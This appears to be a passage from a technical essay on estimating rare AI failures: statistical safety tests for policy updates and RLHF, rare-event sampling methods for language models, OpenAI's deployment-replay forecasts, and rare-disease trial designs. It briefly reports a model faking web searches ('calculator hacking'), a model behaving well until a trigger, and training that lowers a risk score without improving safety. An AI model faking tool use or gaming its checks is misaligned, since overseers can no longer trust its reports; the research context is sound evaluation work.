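As with scenarios and their rewordings, the number of environments matters more than the number of runs in each. If a robot works safely in 30 randomly chosen buildings, the developer can be 95% confident that it would be unsafe in fewer than 9.5% of buildings of that kind, and more runs in the same buildings would not lower this figure.

The premise of random sampling fails if developers choose environments for convenience. A company that tests its cars in cities without snow has not drawn those cities at random from all the cities it may later enter. Even a random sample can miss rare environments. If one environment in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 30 has about a 3% chance of including one. The guarantee can still be correct when the sample misses them, because it limits how often the policy meets an environment it can't handle but not how badly the policy behaves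 there.

### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian approach to training language models. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The paper's algorithm, HC-RLHF, uses two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It trains the language model to produce answers with high reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold. It then runs a t-test on separate prompts and returns the trained model only if the upper bound on the average cost is also below the threshold.

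In the main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small model 30 times on resampled data sets of 1,000 examples, with δ = 10%. None of the 30 models was unsafe by the cost model's measure. If the trials were independent, that result is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the algorithm's error rate is below 10%. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would stop an unsafe one.

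A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a cost constraint but no statistical test. Chittepu and colleagues used a larger model, 4,000 prompts for the safety test, and five thresholds ranging from 0 to a much stricter −12. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each threshold had only one trial, so this is weak evidence about how often either method fails. In a separate comparison on 100 new prompts, a GPT-4-class model judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, with the rest tied. HC-RLHF also won on helpfulness, by 55% to 30%, so the extra caution did not make the answers less useful.

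The guarantee covers only the average cost over all prompts, which a rare situation barely affects. If a situation makes up 0.01% of prompts, a random set of 4,000 has a 67% chance of containing no example of it. The cost model, which learned from human comparisons, may also score rare kinds of harm wrongly, and adding test prompts would not correct that. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as in training, and they warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common.

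The Seldonian framework allows a constraint on the failure rate in the target situation, tested only on prompts from that situation. The algorithm will then return "No Solution Found" until it has enough such prompts, which may take a long time.

### When the baseline is the hazard

All these algorithms treat refusing to change as safe. In the Seldonian framework this is true by definition, because the designer assigns "No Solution Found" a value of g that satisfies every constraint. An algorithm that always refuses therefore meets any safety guarantee. Thomas and colleagues (2019) say this approach suits applications that already have a way of making decisions, but may not be viable where a decision other than refusing has to be made.

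The old behaviour can itself be dangerous, however. If a car illegally passes stopped school buses, rejecting an update for lack of evidence means the car keeps passing them. The insulin experiment had the same problem on a smaller scale, because the physician's ranges included settings that caused frequent low blood sugar, and "No Solution Found" meant the patient kept using those ranges.

Suppose developers know that the baseline fails in 40% of target cases, and they have 20 staged cases in which to test a change. They could adopt the change only if they can show it is better, adopt it if it fails in less than 40% of the test cases, or adopt it unless they can show it is worse. If a change that makes no difference may have at most a 5% chance of being judged better, and at most a 5% chance of being judged worse, these rules allow at most 3, 7 and 12 failures respectively. The table shows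 each rule's chance of adopting a change that lowers the failure rate to 20% and one that raises it to 60%.

| Rule | Change fails 20% | Change fails 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt if proved better | 41% | under 0.01% |
| Adopt if it looks better | 97% | 2% |
| Adopt unless proved worse | over 99.9% | 58% |

The first rule rejects the good change more than half the time. If the system then encounters the target situation 1,000 times before the next review, keeping the baseline causes about 200 extra failures. A test against an absolute safety limit of 1% would be stricter still, because no result from 20 cases could pass it. The usual 5% limit on false passes makes sense if wrongly changing the system is much worse than wrongly keeping the baseline. When the baseline is known to be dangerous, developers need a separate reason to believe that a wrong change would be much worse.

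There are good reasons to keep the old behaviour by default. The baseline's failures are at least partly known, and people may have learned to work around them, while a new policy can fail in ways that g does not measure. The table also leaves out how developers find their candidates. A developer who tries many changes and submits the one that looks best will often submit one that did well by luck, and may have commercial reasons to want it approved. Approving changes unless they are proved worse would also give developers a reason to run small tests, because a test with no cases can never prove a change worse. Thomas and colleagues mention a weaker type of algorithm that works this way, returning a solution unless the available data would let a third party show that it is harmful. They did not pursue it because it can return solutions however little data it has and gives no satisfying guarantee.

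This reply justifies a demanding test for changes, but it doesn't make a dangerous baseline safe. There is often a third option, such as handing the situation to a human or switching off the function until there is more evidence. A robotaxi company could keep its cars away from school bus routes at the relevant hours. If such a fallback is available and carries little risk, it is a better default than either the old or the new version, and both should have to pass the test.

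If there is no such fallback, the default should depend on direct evidence about the baseline. If that evidence shows that the baseline often fails in the target situation, it seems reasonable to adopt a change that looks better in a test fixed in advance, and to keep checking it after release. The developer should then claim only that the change is probably an improvement. If nobody has measured how often the baseline fails there, "No Solution Found" gives no assurance about either version.

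## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

In plain sampling, most tests are cases that the system handles well, so checking that it meets a strict safety limit takes many tests. Testers can learn more from the same number of tests by sampling dangerous cases more often than they occur, by approaching the failure in steps, or by extrapolating from near-failures.

### Oversampling dangerous cases

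Let P(x) be how often a case x occurs in use, and Q(x) how often the testers choose it. Importance sampling gives each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x). With n tests, and h(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × [h(x₁) P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + h(xₙ) P(xₙ)/Q(xₙ)]

This is the same correction that lets a developer judge a new policy from old records, applied to situations instead of actions.

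Suppose 0.1% of a driverless car's encounters with stopped school buses happen at night in heavy rain. Testers stage 1,000 encounters, half of them in those conditions. The car fails in 50 of the 500 rainy night tests and in none of the others. Each failure is weighted by how often those conditions occur in real driving divided by how often they occur in the tests, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.01%. In 1,000 randomly chosen encounters, the car would have a 90% chance of never failing.

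Because the testers fixed the number of tests in each group beforehand, this is also an example of stratified sampling, which has a simpler formula. If group k makes up a share wₖ of real use and has failure rate pₖ, the overall rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here that is 0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0%, which is again 0.01%.

The estimate is precise about the known danger but not about the other 99.9% of encounters. The 500 tests there without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, whereas 1,000 random tests without a failure would have given an upper bound of 0.3%. A single failure in ordinary conditions would have had a weight of about 2 and raised the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%. Oversampling tightens a bound when most of the uncertainty comes from the known danger, but in this example most of it comes from ordinary encounters. The estimate also depends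 on correct weights. If rainy nights make up 0.3% of encounters, the true rate is three times the estimate, and more staged tests would not reveal the error.

When testers don't know which conditions are dangerous, they can search for them using a method described in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by the assurance company DNV. A statistical model, updated after each test, estimates where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies and is used to choose further tests near it. Testers then draw some cases from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation. The normal cases guard against errors in the statistical model, because if half the cases come from normal operation, no case's weight can exceed 2. In simulations of a car braking behind another and a drone holding its height, the method gave less variable estimates and tighter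 bounds than plain sampling. DNV notes that the guarantee still depends on the simulator and on the assumed mix of operating conditions.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on language models small enough that they could check the estimates. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often it produced particular word fragments, and chose fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find anything in most cases, and importance sampling gave the best estimates.

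However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and if those inputs are hard to find, its estimate will probably be zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that need no failing input. One of them records the model's internal state on each of the 65,536 inputs, splits every state into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would lead to the failure. The method assumes the two parts are independent. It beat plain sampling but generally not importance sampling.

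These models had at most four layers, and their inputs came from distributions defined by formula. Nobody has such a formula for real users' messages. One way around this is to fix the message and estimate how often the model's answer to it is harmful, since a language model assigns a known probability to every possible answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then reweighted them to match the original model's probabilities. If the altered version gives some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each sample of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

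The same researchers also tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 313 harmful requests. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word, but when they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewordings of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one message can't be taken as an estimate for the situation it represents.

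The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. If it almost never produces a kind of failure that makes up half of the original's failures, the estimate will usually be about half the true value. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different methods reproduce a model's real failures, using a billion labelled responses from a small model. Its 21 tasks covered behaviours that occurred between once in ten and once in 100,000 responses. No method reproduced the failures faithfully with little compute. Methods that only adjusted the model's instructions or internal state improved little after about 100,000 model runs. Training on real examples of the behaviour caught up with them only after about a million runs, because it first required plain sampling to find those examples.

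### Approaching the failure in steps

Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, needs a score for how severe each outcome is, such as how close a car came to hitting something. Testers run a first batch of cases and keep the most severe tenth. They generate variations of these, keep only variations that are at least as severe, and take the most severe tenth of the new batch. They repeat this until a good share of the cases are failures. If F₁, F₂, … are the increasingly severe events along the way, then

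P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(failure | Fₘ₋₁)

Six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a combined probability of one in a million. If each step uses 1,000 cases, and every step after the first carries over 100 of them from the step before, the estimate takes 5,500 tests. Plain sampling would need a million tests on average to find one failure.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this to language models with a system called RARETRAP. One failure they studied was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), which wastes computing power. They used the length of the answer as the severity score. The table shows the steps for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort.

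| Step | Length the answer had to reach | Share that reached it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 878 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 4 | 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 tests. Plain sampling with the same number of tests would have found one such answer on average. If the cases in each step were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, compared with 90% for plain sampling. The real error is larger, because each batch consists of variations on a few survivors.

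Eshra and colleagues report that RARETRAP can work with as few as 200 tests, but only for failures that are not rare. The procedure stops early if at least 20 of the first 200 answers are failures, an estimated failure rate of at least 10%, which plain sampling can also measure. This happened in 16 of 40 runs on openly available models. Estimating the rarer failures took between 1,900 and 3,700 tests. In four settings where plain sampling was also feasible, the average of five RARETRAP runs agreed with the plain-sampling estimate. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

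The larger problem is that the probability refers to artificial prompts, not messages that people have sent. RARETRAP needs prompts that it can vary gradually, so it converts random points into strings of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small helper model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first batch of these strings for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results also depend heavily on the choice of helper model. Qwen3.8-27B fell into extreme repetition on 5% of prompts with one helper and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues warn that readers should treat the results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The results can still show which of two models is more prone to a failure on the same prompts.

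Testers can also take the steps within a single answer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. The original model generates all the text, so the method does not depend on an altered version failing in the same ways. It was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

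### Extrapolating from near-failures

A test without failures can still contain information, because some cases came closer to failing than others. Jones and colleagues use this to forecast the worst case among many more queries than they test. They measure each query's elicitation probability P, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour in question, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln P)

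They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among n queries should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of queries exceeds, so the forecast is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln P of the worst query by the same factor, which is 0.75 in the invented example below.

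| Number of queries | −ln P of the worst query | P of the worst query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 3.4% |

Small measurement errors become much larger in the forecast. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a probability of 0.5% instead of 0.25%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 9.8%.

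Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk from any one query among 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as many. For requests for dangerous information, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of whether a model would choose options such as seeking power were better, with an average error of five percentage points in the highest probability.

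An independent test on real messages was less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

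The difference is probably due to how varied the queries were. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each dangerous substance by repeatedly giving one model the same instruction, so their queries probably resembled each other more than real messages do. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can fail badly if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, a particularly effective kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, so the line described only the ordinary prompts. A set of 891 almost always contained at least one. Changing how the line is drawn can't help if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

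Messages from a rare target situation are inputs of this kind. In a random sample of messages, the ten highest scores will mostly come from other situations, so a developer who wants to extrapolate should collect the test queries from the target situation.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that the forecast becomes accurate. In their main experiment with a language model, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. They tested the idea only on models of up to eight billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

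### Scoring an estimate

The errors that Jones and colleagues report treat a forecast ten times too low as no worse than one ten times too high. For a safety claim, the first is much worse. Wu and Hilton used a loss that reflects this. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and estimates are often zero when failures are rare. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

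Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead used a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They compared Wu and Hilton's recombination method with their own stepwise method, which works on a model's internal states. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the stepwise method did better on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on the use. For approving a behaviour change, a method that tends to overestimate is preferable, but its estimate is still not an upper confidence bound.

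### Replaying real conversations

The most extensive public test of whether developers can predict failure rates before release comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just before one of the model's answers.
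2. Have the new model write that answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use a grading model to count the known kinds.
4. Use the share of answers with each kind as the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare.

The method replays real conversations, so it needs no artificial prompts and its mix of situations is close to the real one. The model also rarely identifies the replayed conversations as tests.

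The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four versions of ChatGPT's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about the use of tools. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March, but replaced them in April after improving the simulation. They froze the new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier versions were retrospective.

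They compared the method with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test, which covers only harmful content and uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was a forecast that nothing would change.

| Comparison | Simulation | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction right, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 (hard prompts) |
| Direction right, all changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 (hard prompts) |
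| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all behaviours | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 ("no change") |
| Better forecast, changes of at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 ("no change") |

The first two rows cover three successive releases. Three of the hard-prompt test's six misses on large changes were for extremist content, where it found no failures in any version and so could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. In real use, the rate of such content varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers. Even a set of prompts designed to provoke failures can evidently be too small or narrow to detect changes in a rare one.

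The rows for large changes make the simulation look more useful than it would be in practice, because developers don't know before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of the "no change" forecast, and the planned test for an advantage gave a p-value of 0.66. The comparison with hard prompts gave a p-value of 0.047, but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

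The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The previous version's rate was 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have considered the problem nearly solved when it had roughly tripled.

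To find the cause of the largest errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates still differed from those in real use, so these errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation. The median error was already a modest factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI also used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and acknowledges that the estimates sometimes have significant biases.

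Replaying is harder for models that act through tools, because the new model may run a command that the old one never ran. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, and past tool responses. A judging model picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Outside auditors can use public conversations. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data.

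Replaying can miss rare failures, as any random sample can. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If a situation makes up one message in 10,000, a replay of 700,000 messages contains about 70 relevant ones. If the model fails on none of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is still 4.2%.

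Williams and colleagues suggest combining replay with stratified sampling in future, which seems the most promising option for situations that already occur in use. Even if a situation makes up only 0.01% of messages, a large service would have the 3,000 or so random cases needed to put a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, if a reliable filter can pick them out. The result would cover only the new model's next answer in conversations that users had with the old model.

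### Frequencies and severity scores

All of these methods rely on knowing how often different cases occur. Importance sampling needs these frequencies for its weights, and replay takes them from past use. Subset simulation and tail extrapolation also need a severity score that rises smoothly towards the failure. A claim about the target situation requires knowing the mix of cases within it, but not how common the situation itself is.

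Many failures have no natural severity score. Xun and colleagues point out that most unwanted behaviours, such as an agent trying to hack a website, either happen or don't. If every safe outcome gets the same score, subset simulation has no most severe tenth to start from and becomes plain sampling. The probability of a bad answer can serve as a score, but only if it increases before the failure becomes likely. A model that behaves well until it meets a particular trigger may have a low probability of failure on every test that lacks the trigger.

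A suitable score exists for the San Francisco blackout. The backlog of confirmation requests from Waymo's cars presumably grew with the number of cars at dark signals, so engineers could have simulated the request queue and approached the failure in steps. To turn the result into a probability, they would also have needed to know how often power cuts of each size occur. For a situation without precedent, there are no such frequencies, and any severity score has to come from milder situations.

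## How trials in rare diseases work with few patients

Drug developers often have too few cases as well, and they can't stage more. The United States counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people (Garczarek, Muehlemann and colleagues, *Bayesian Strategies in Rare Diseases*, 2022), but many diseases are far rarer. Barth syndrome, a genetic disease, has only 200 to 300 known cases in the world, according to The Biologist's *Clinical trials for rare diseases* (2024). To show with 95% confidence that a serious side effect occurs in fewer than 1% of patients, a trial would need 299 patients and no cases of the side effect. Those 299 patients could be everyone known to have Barth syndrome.

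In an ordinary trial, researchers assign patients at random to the new treatment or to a control group, which gets a placebo or the existing treatment. In rare disease trials, researchers try to learn more from each patient or find a substitute for the control group.

### Comparing patients with themselves

In a crossover trial, each patient takes both treatments in random order, with a break between them (the washout) so that the effect of the first can fade. Differences between patients are often larger than the effect of a drug, and they cancel out when researchers compare each patient with themselves.

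Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome among patients, d the difference that the trial should detect, and ρ the correlation between two measurements of the same patient. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the total number of patients is

separate groups: 4 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ²/d²

crossover: 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ²/d²

If d is half of σ, a trial with separate groups needs about 100 patients. A crossover trial needs about 15 if ρ is 0.7, or 17 with a correction for small samples. Even if ρ were zero, it would need only 50, because each patient provides a result for both treatments.

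The design works only if the disease is stable and the effect of the treatment wears off. It can't be used for a cure, or for an outcome like death that can happen only once. The result is biased if the washout, the gap between treatments, is too short. If half of the drug's effect persists into the placebo period, patients who took the drug first show only half the true difference. Patients who took the placebo first show all of it, so the average over both orders is three quarters of the true effect.

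An N-of-1 trial repeats the crossover several times in a single patient. If the drug does nothing, the patient has a one in 32 chance of doing better on it in all of five pairs of periods, so five pairs can be enough to show that it works for that person. Doctors can learn almost nothing about other patients from the result, and The Biologist reports that doctors use such trials mainly in clinical care, not to develop new drugs.

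In a randomised withdrawal trial, everyone starts on the drug, and researchers then randomly assign those who improve to stay on it or switch to a placebo. Suppose a drug helps 40% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average effect in an ordinary trial is then only 40% as large as the effect on the patients it helps, so the trial needs about six times (1/0.4²) as many patients as a trial of those patients alone. A withdrawal trial has to enrol 2.5 times (1/0.4) as many to find enough patients who improve, which is less than half the number the ordinary trial needs. Patients also spend less time on placebo, because they can go back to the drug as soon as they get worse.

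The design needs more patients if some of them improved for reasons other than the drug. Stopping some drugs also causes withdrawal symptoms, which can make the drug look more effective than it is. The design gives particularly weak evidence of safety, because patients who have bad side effects tend to drop out before random assignment.

### Changing the plan as results arrive

Adaptive trials use early results to change the rest of the trial, under rules fixed in advance. The FDA's *Innovative Designs for Clinical Trials of Cellular and Gene Therapy Products* (2025), a draft guidance for small populations, lists designs that let a trial stop early, change the number of patients, concentrate on the patients most likely to benefit, or select a dose.

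Trials that can stop early can need far fewer patients. Suppose researchers want to distinguish a drug that helps 30% of patients from one that helps only 10%. They treat ten patients and stop if at most one improves. Otherwise they treat 19 more and declare success if at least six of the 29 improve. If the drug helps only 10%, the trial stops after ten patients 74% of the time and uses 15 on average, with a false-positive rate below 5%. However, there is a 15% chance that researchers will abandon a drug that helps 30% of patients after treating the first ten. The FDA warns that adapting a trial without a fixed plan can inflate the chance of a wrong conclusion, as happened to the developer who extended a 299-case test after seeing a failure.

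A more controversial method, response-adaptive randomisation, gives new patients a higher chance of getting whichever treatment has done better so far. This can make recruitment easier and put fewer patients on the worse treatment. Garczarek and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that sells trial services, think most of the usual objections don't apply to rare diseases, but they acknowledge a risk of bias if the patients or their standard care change during the trial.

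Suppose a drug has no effect, but its first few patients happen to do well, so the trial gives it to a larger share of later patients. Of the first 100 patients, half get the drug, and 30% recover in both groups. Of the next 100, 80 get the drug, and better general care raises recovery to 50% in both groups. Over the whole trial, 42% of patients on the drug recover, compared with 36% of the others. Comparing patients only with others from the same period removes this false difference, but in a small trial each period may have too few controls for a reliable comparison.

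Researchers can also randomise the same patients more than once. In a sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial, or SMART, each patient's next treatment depends on how they responded to the last. The small-sample version, called snSMART, uses the extra stages mainly to get more information from each patient. In The Biologist, the biostatistician Kelley Kidwell described one that first assigns patients to a placebo, a low dose or a high dose, and then reassigns the placebo group to one of the doses. If 30 patients start in three equal groups, each dose ends up with results from 15 patients instead of ten, and everyone gets the drug at some point. As in a crossover trial, the disease has to remain fairly stable throughout, and earlier treatment can bias later results.

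### Controls from outside the trial

A trial can also give every patient the new treatment and compare the results with records of other patients. These external controls often come from natural-history studies, which track the disease in patients who don't receive the treatment. If the outcome without treatment were known exactly, such a trial would need a quarter as many patients as a trial with two groups, or about 25 instead of 100 in the crossover example.

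In practice the records contain errors that more trial patients can't correct. If the patients in the records were sicker than those in the trial, a useless drug will look effective, and a larger trial will make the false result look more certain. The FDA therefore wants the two groups to be as similar as possible in disease severity, care and other factors that affect the outcome, and in how researchers collected the data.

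Patients can also serve as their own control without taking a placebo, if researchers have good measurements from before treatment. Duke-Margolis' *On the RISE* (2025), a summary of a workshop held with the FDA, describes a trial in severe haemophilia A that compared each patient's bleeding rate before and during treatment. The comparison was a secondary measure, and the FDA approved the drug in 2023. According to the FDA's guidance, such comparisons are especially persuasive if everyone with the disease deteriorates and the treatment is expected to improve their condition.

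They are much less persuasive if symptoms come and go, because patients tend to join a trial when they are at their worst. Suppose the correlation between two measurements of the same patient is 0.6, and the trial enrols patients whose symptoms are two standard deviations worse than average. At the next measurement, their symptoms will be only 1.2 standard deviations worse on average, even without treatment. This improvement of 0.8 standard deviations, called regression to the mean, is larger than the half standard deviation that the crossover trial was designed to detect.

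Basket trials test one treatment in several diseases, usually because the diseases share a cause. A trial can enrol ten patients with each of five diseases under one protocol, and the 50 patients together give a more precise estimate than any one group. But the combined estimate can be wrong for a disease that responds differently. If the drug helps 40% of patients with four of the diseases and 5% of those with the fifth, the average is 33%, which is far too high for the fifth. Statisticians usually use a hierarchical model to decide how much each group's results should influence the estimates for the others.

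### The FDA's position in late 2026

The FDA has become more flexible about the kinds of evidence it accepts for rare diseases, but it has not officially lowered the legal standard of "substantial evidence" that a drug works. In September 2025 it introduced the Rare Disease Evidence Principles, which allow approval based on one adequate and well-controlled study plus strong confirmatory evidence, such as biological data, laboratory models, case reports or natural-history studies. The process is for treatments that target a known genetic defect, generally in fewer than 1,000 US patients. These patients must face rapid deterioration and have no adequate alternative. Companies must apply for the process before their main trial begins, and the FDA may require further studies after approval.

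FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) goes further for treatments tailored to a genetic defect that very few people have. Under this draft guidance, a developer would have to

- identify the defect that causes the disease
- design a treatment that targets it or its immediate effects
- know how the disease develops without treatment
- confirm that the treatment reached its target
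- show that patients improved

The first trial in humans could then also provide the main evidence for approval. The developer would still have to explain why a randomised trial isn't feasible and show that chance or natural variation doesn't reasonably explain the improvement.

The framework also allows some conclusions about patients who were not in any trial. Many gene-editing treatments have a replaceable part that guides them to a particular mutation. After approval for some mutations in a gene, a developer could add a version for another mutation without first testing it in patients. The developer would need laboratory evidence that the new version edits the right place, and an assessment of whether it edits the wrong ones. There is a physical reason to borrow evidence from the earlier versions, because most of the treatment stays the same and the developer tests the part that changes.

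The agency is now planning a broader system, the Rare Disease Framework Initiative, which FDA (2026) announced on October 14. It is meant to match evidence requirements to the disease, the patients' needs, the type of product and what small populations can realistically provide. At a public meeting on October 28, 75 members of the rare-disease community gave feedback. FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), published on November 5, reports that nearly 95% of rare-disease patients have no approved treatment. In it, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas wrote that the agency was still designing the framework and would use the feedback from the meeting.

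The main dispute is over how much weight to give randomised trials. In April 2026, the CLL Society, a leukaemia patients' organisation, asked the FDA in its *Petition for rulemaking* to stop starting from whether a randomised trial is feasible, and instead to choose the design and controls based on the particular disease, with advice from experts on it. The petition would leave the legal standard for approval unchanged. The FDA also invited public comments on statistics for rare-disease studies, the subject of a September workshop announced in Duke-Margolis' *RISE to the Challenge*. Commenters supported flexibility, and a few asked the agency to reconsider its focus on randomised trials, according to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*.

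Doctors for America (2026), a physicians' organisation, accepts flexibility in how developers produce evidence but says they must still show that a drug works. It also wants the FDA to explain publicly how it weighs different kinds of evidence.

The best argument for keeping randomised trials as the starting point seems to be that reliable natural-history data can be hard to collect for rare diseases. Duke-Margolis reports that regulators raised this concern at the 2025 workshop, though they agreed that a randomised control group is unnecessary when such data exist. Having few patients makes a randomised trial difficult, but it also tends to make the records poor. Asking a developer to explain why it can't randomise seems reasonable, provided that the FDA accepts good explanations.

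### The best size for a trial

There is also an argument that a smaller population can justify weaker proof. In 1963, the statistician Theodore Colton proposed a model in which a trial compares two treatments and all later patients get the one that did better. A larger trial makes the wrong choice less likely, but it puts more patients on the worse treatment and leaves fewer to benefit from the result.

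Let N be the total number of patients, n the number in the trial, and e(n) the chance that the trial picks the worse treatment. If half of the trial's patients get each treatment, the expected number who get the worse one is

n/2 + (N − n) × e(n)

Suppose one treatment helps 60% of patients and the other helps 40%, and doctors do not know which is which. The table shows the trial size that minimises this number.

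| Total patients | Best trial size | Chance of picking the worse treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 26 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 98 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 194 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 296 | 0.02% |

If doctors insisted on a 2% error rate for a disease with 100 patients, the trial would use 98 of them, leaving only two to benefit. The best trial size grows slowly in this example because the size of the difference between treatments is known. When the difference could also be very small, larger populations justify much larger trials. Nigel Stallard and colleagues showed in 2017 that, under fairly general conditions, the best trial size grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the population.

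The formula leaves out how harmful a wrong choice is, because patients in the trial suffer the same harm as patients after it. If the harm per patient doubles, the harm during the trial and the harm from a wrong choice afterwards both double, and the best trial size stays the same. So it doesn't follow that an AI system that will face only a few dangerous situations needs less proof.

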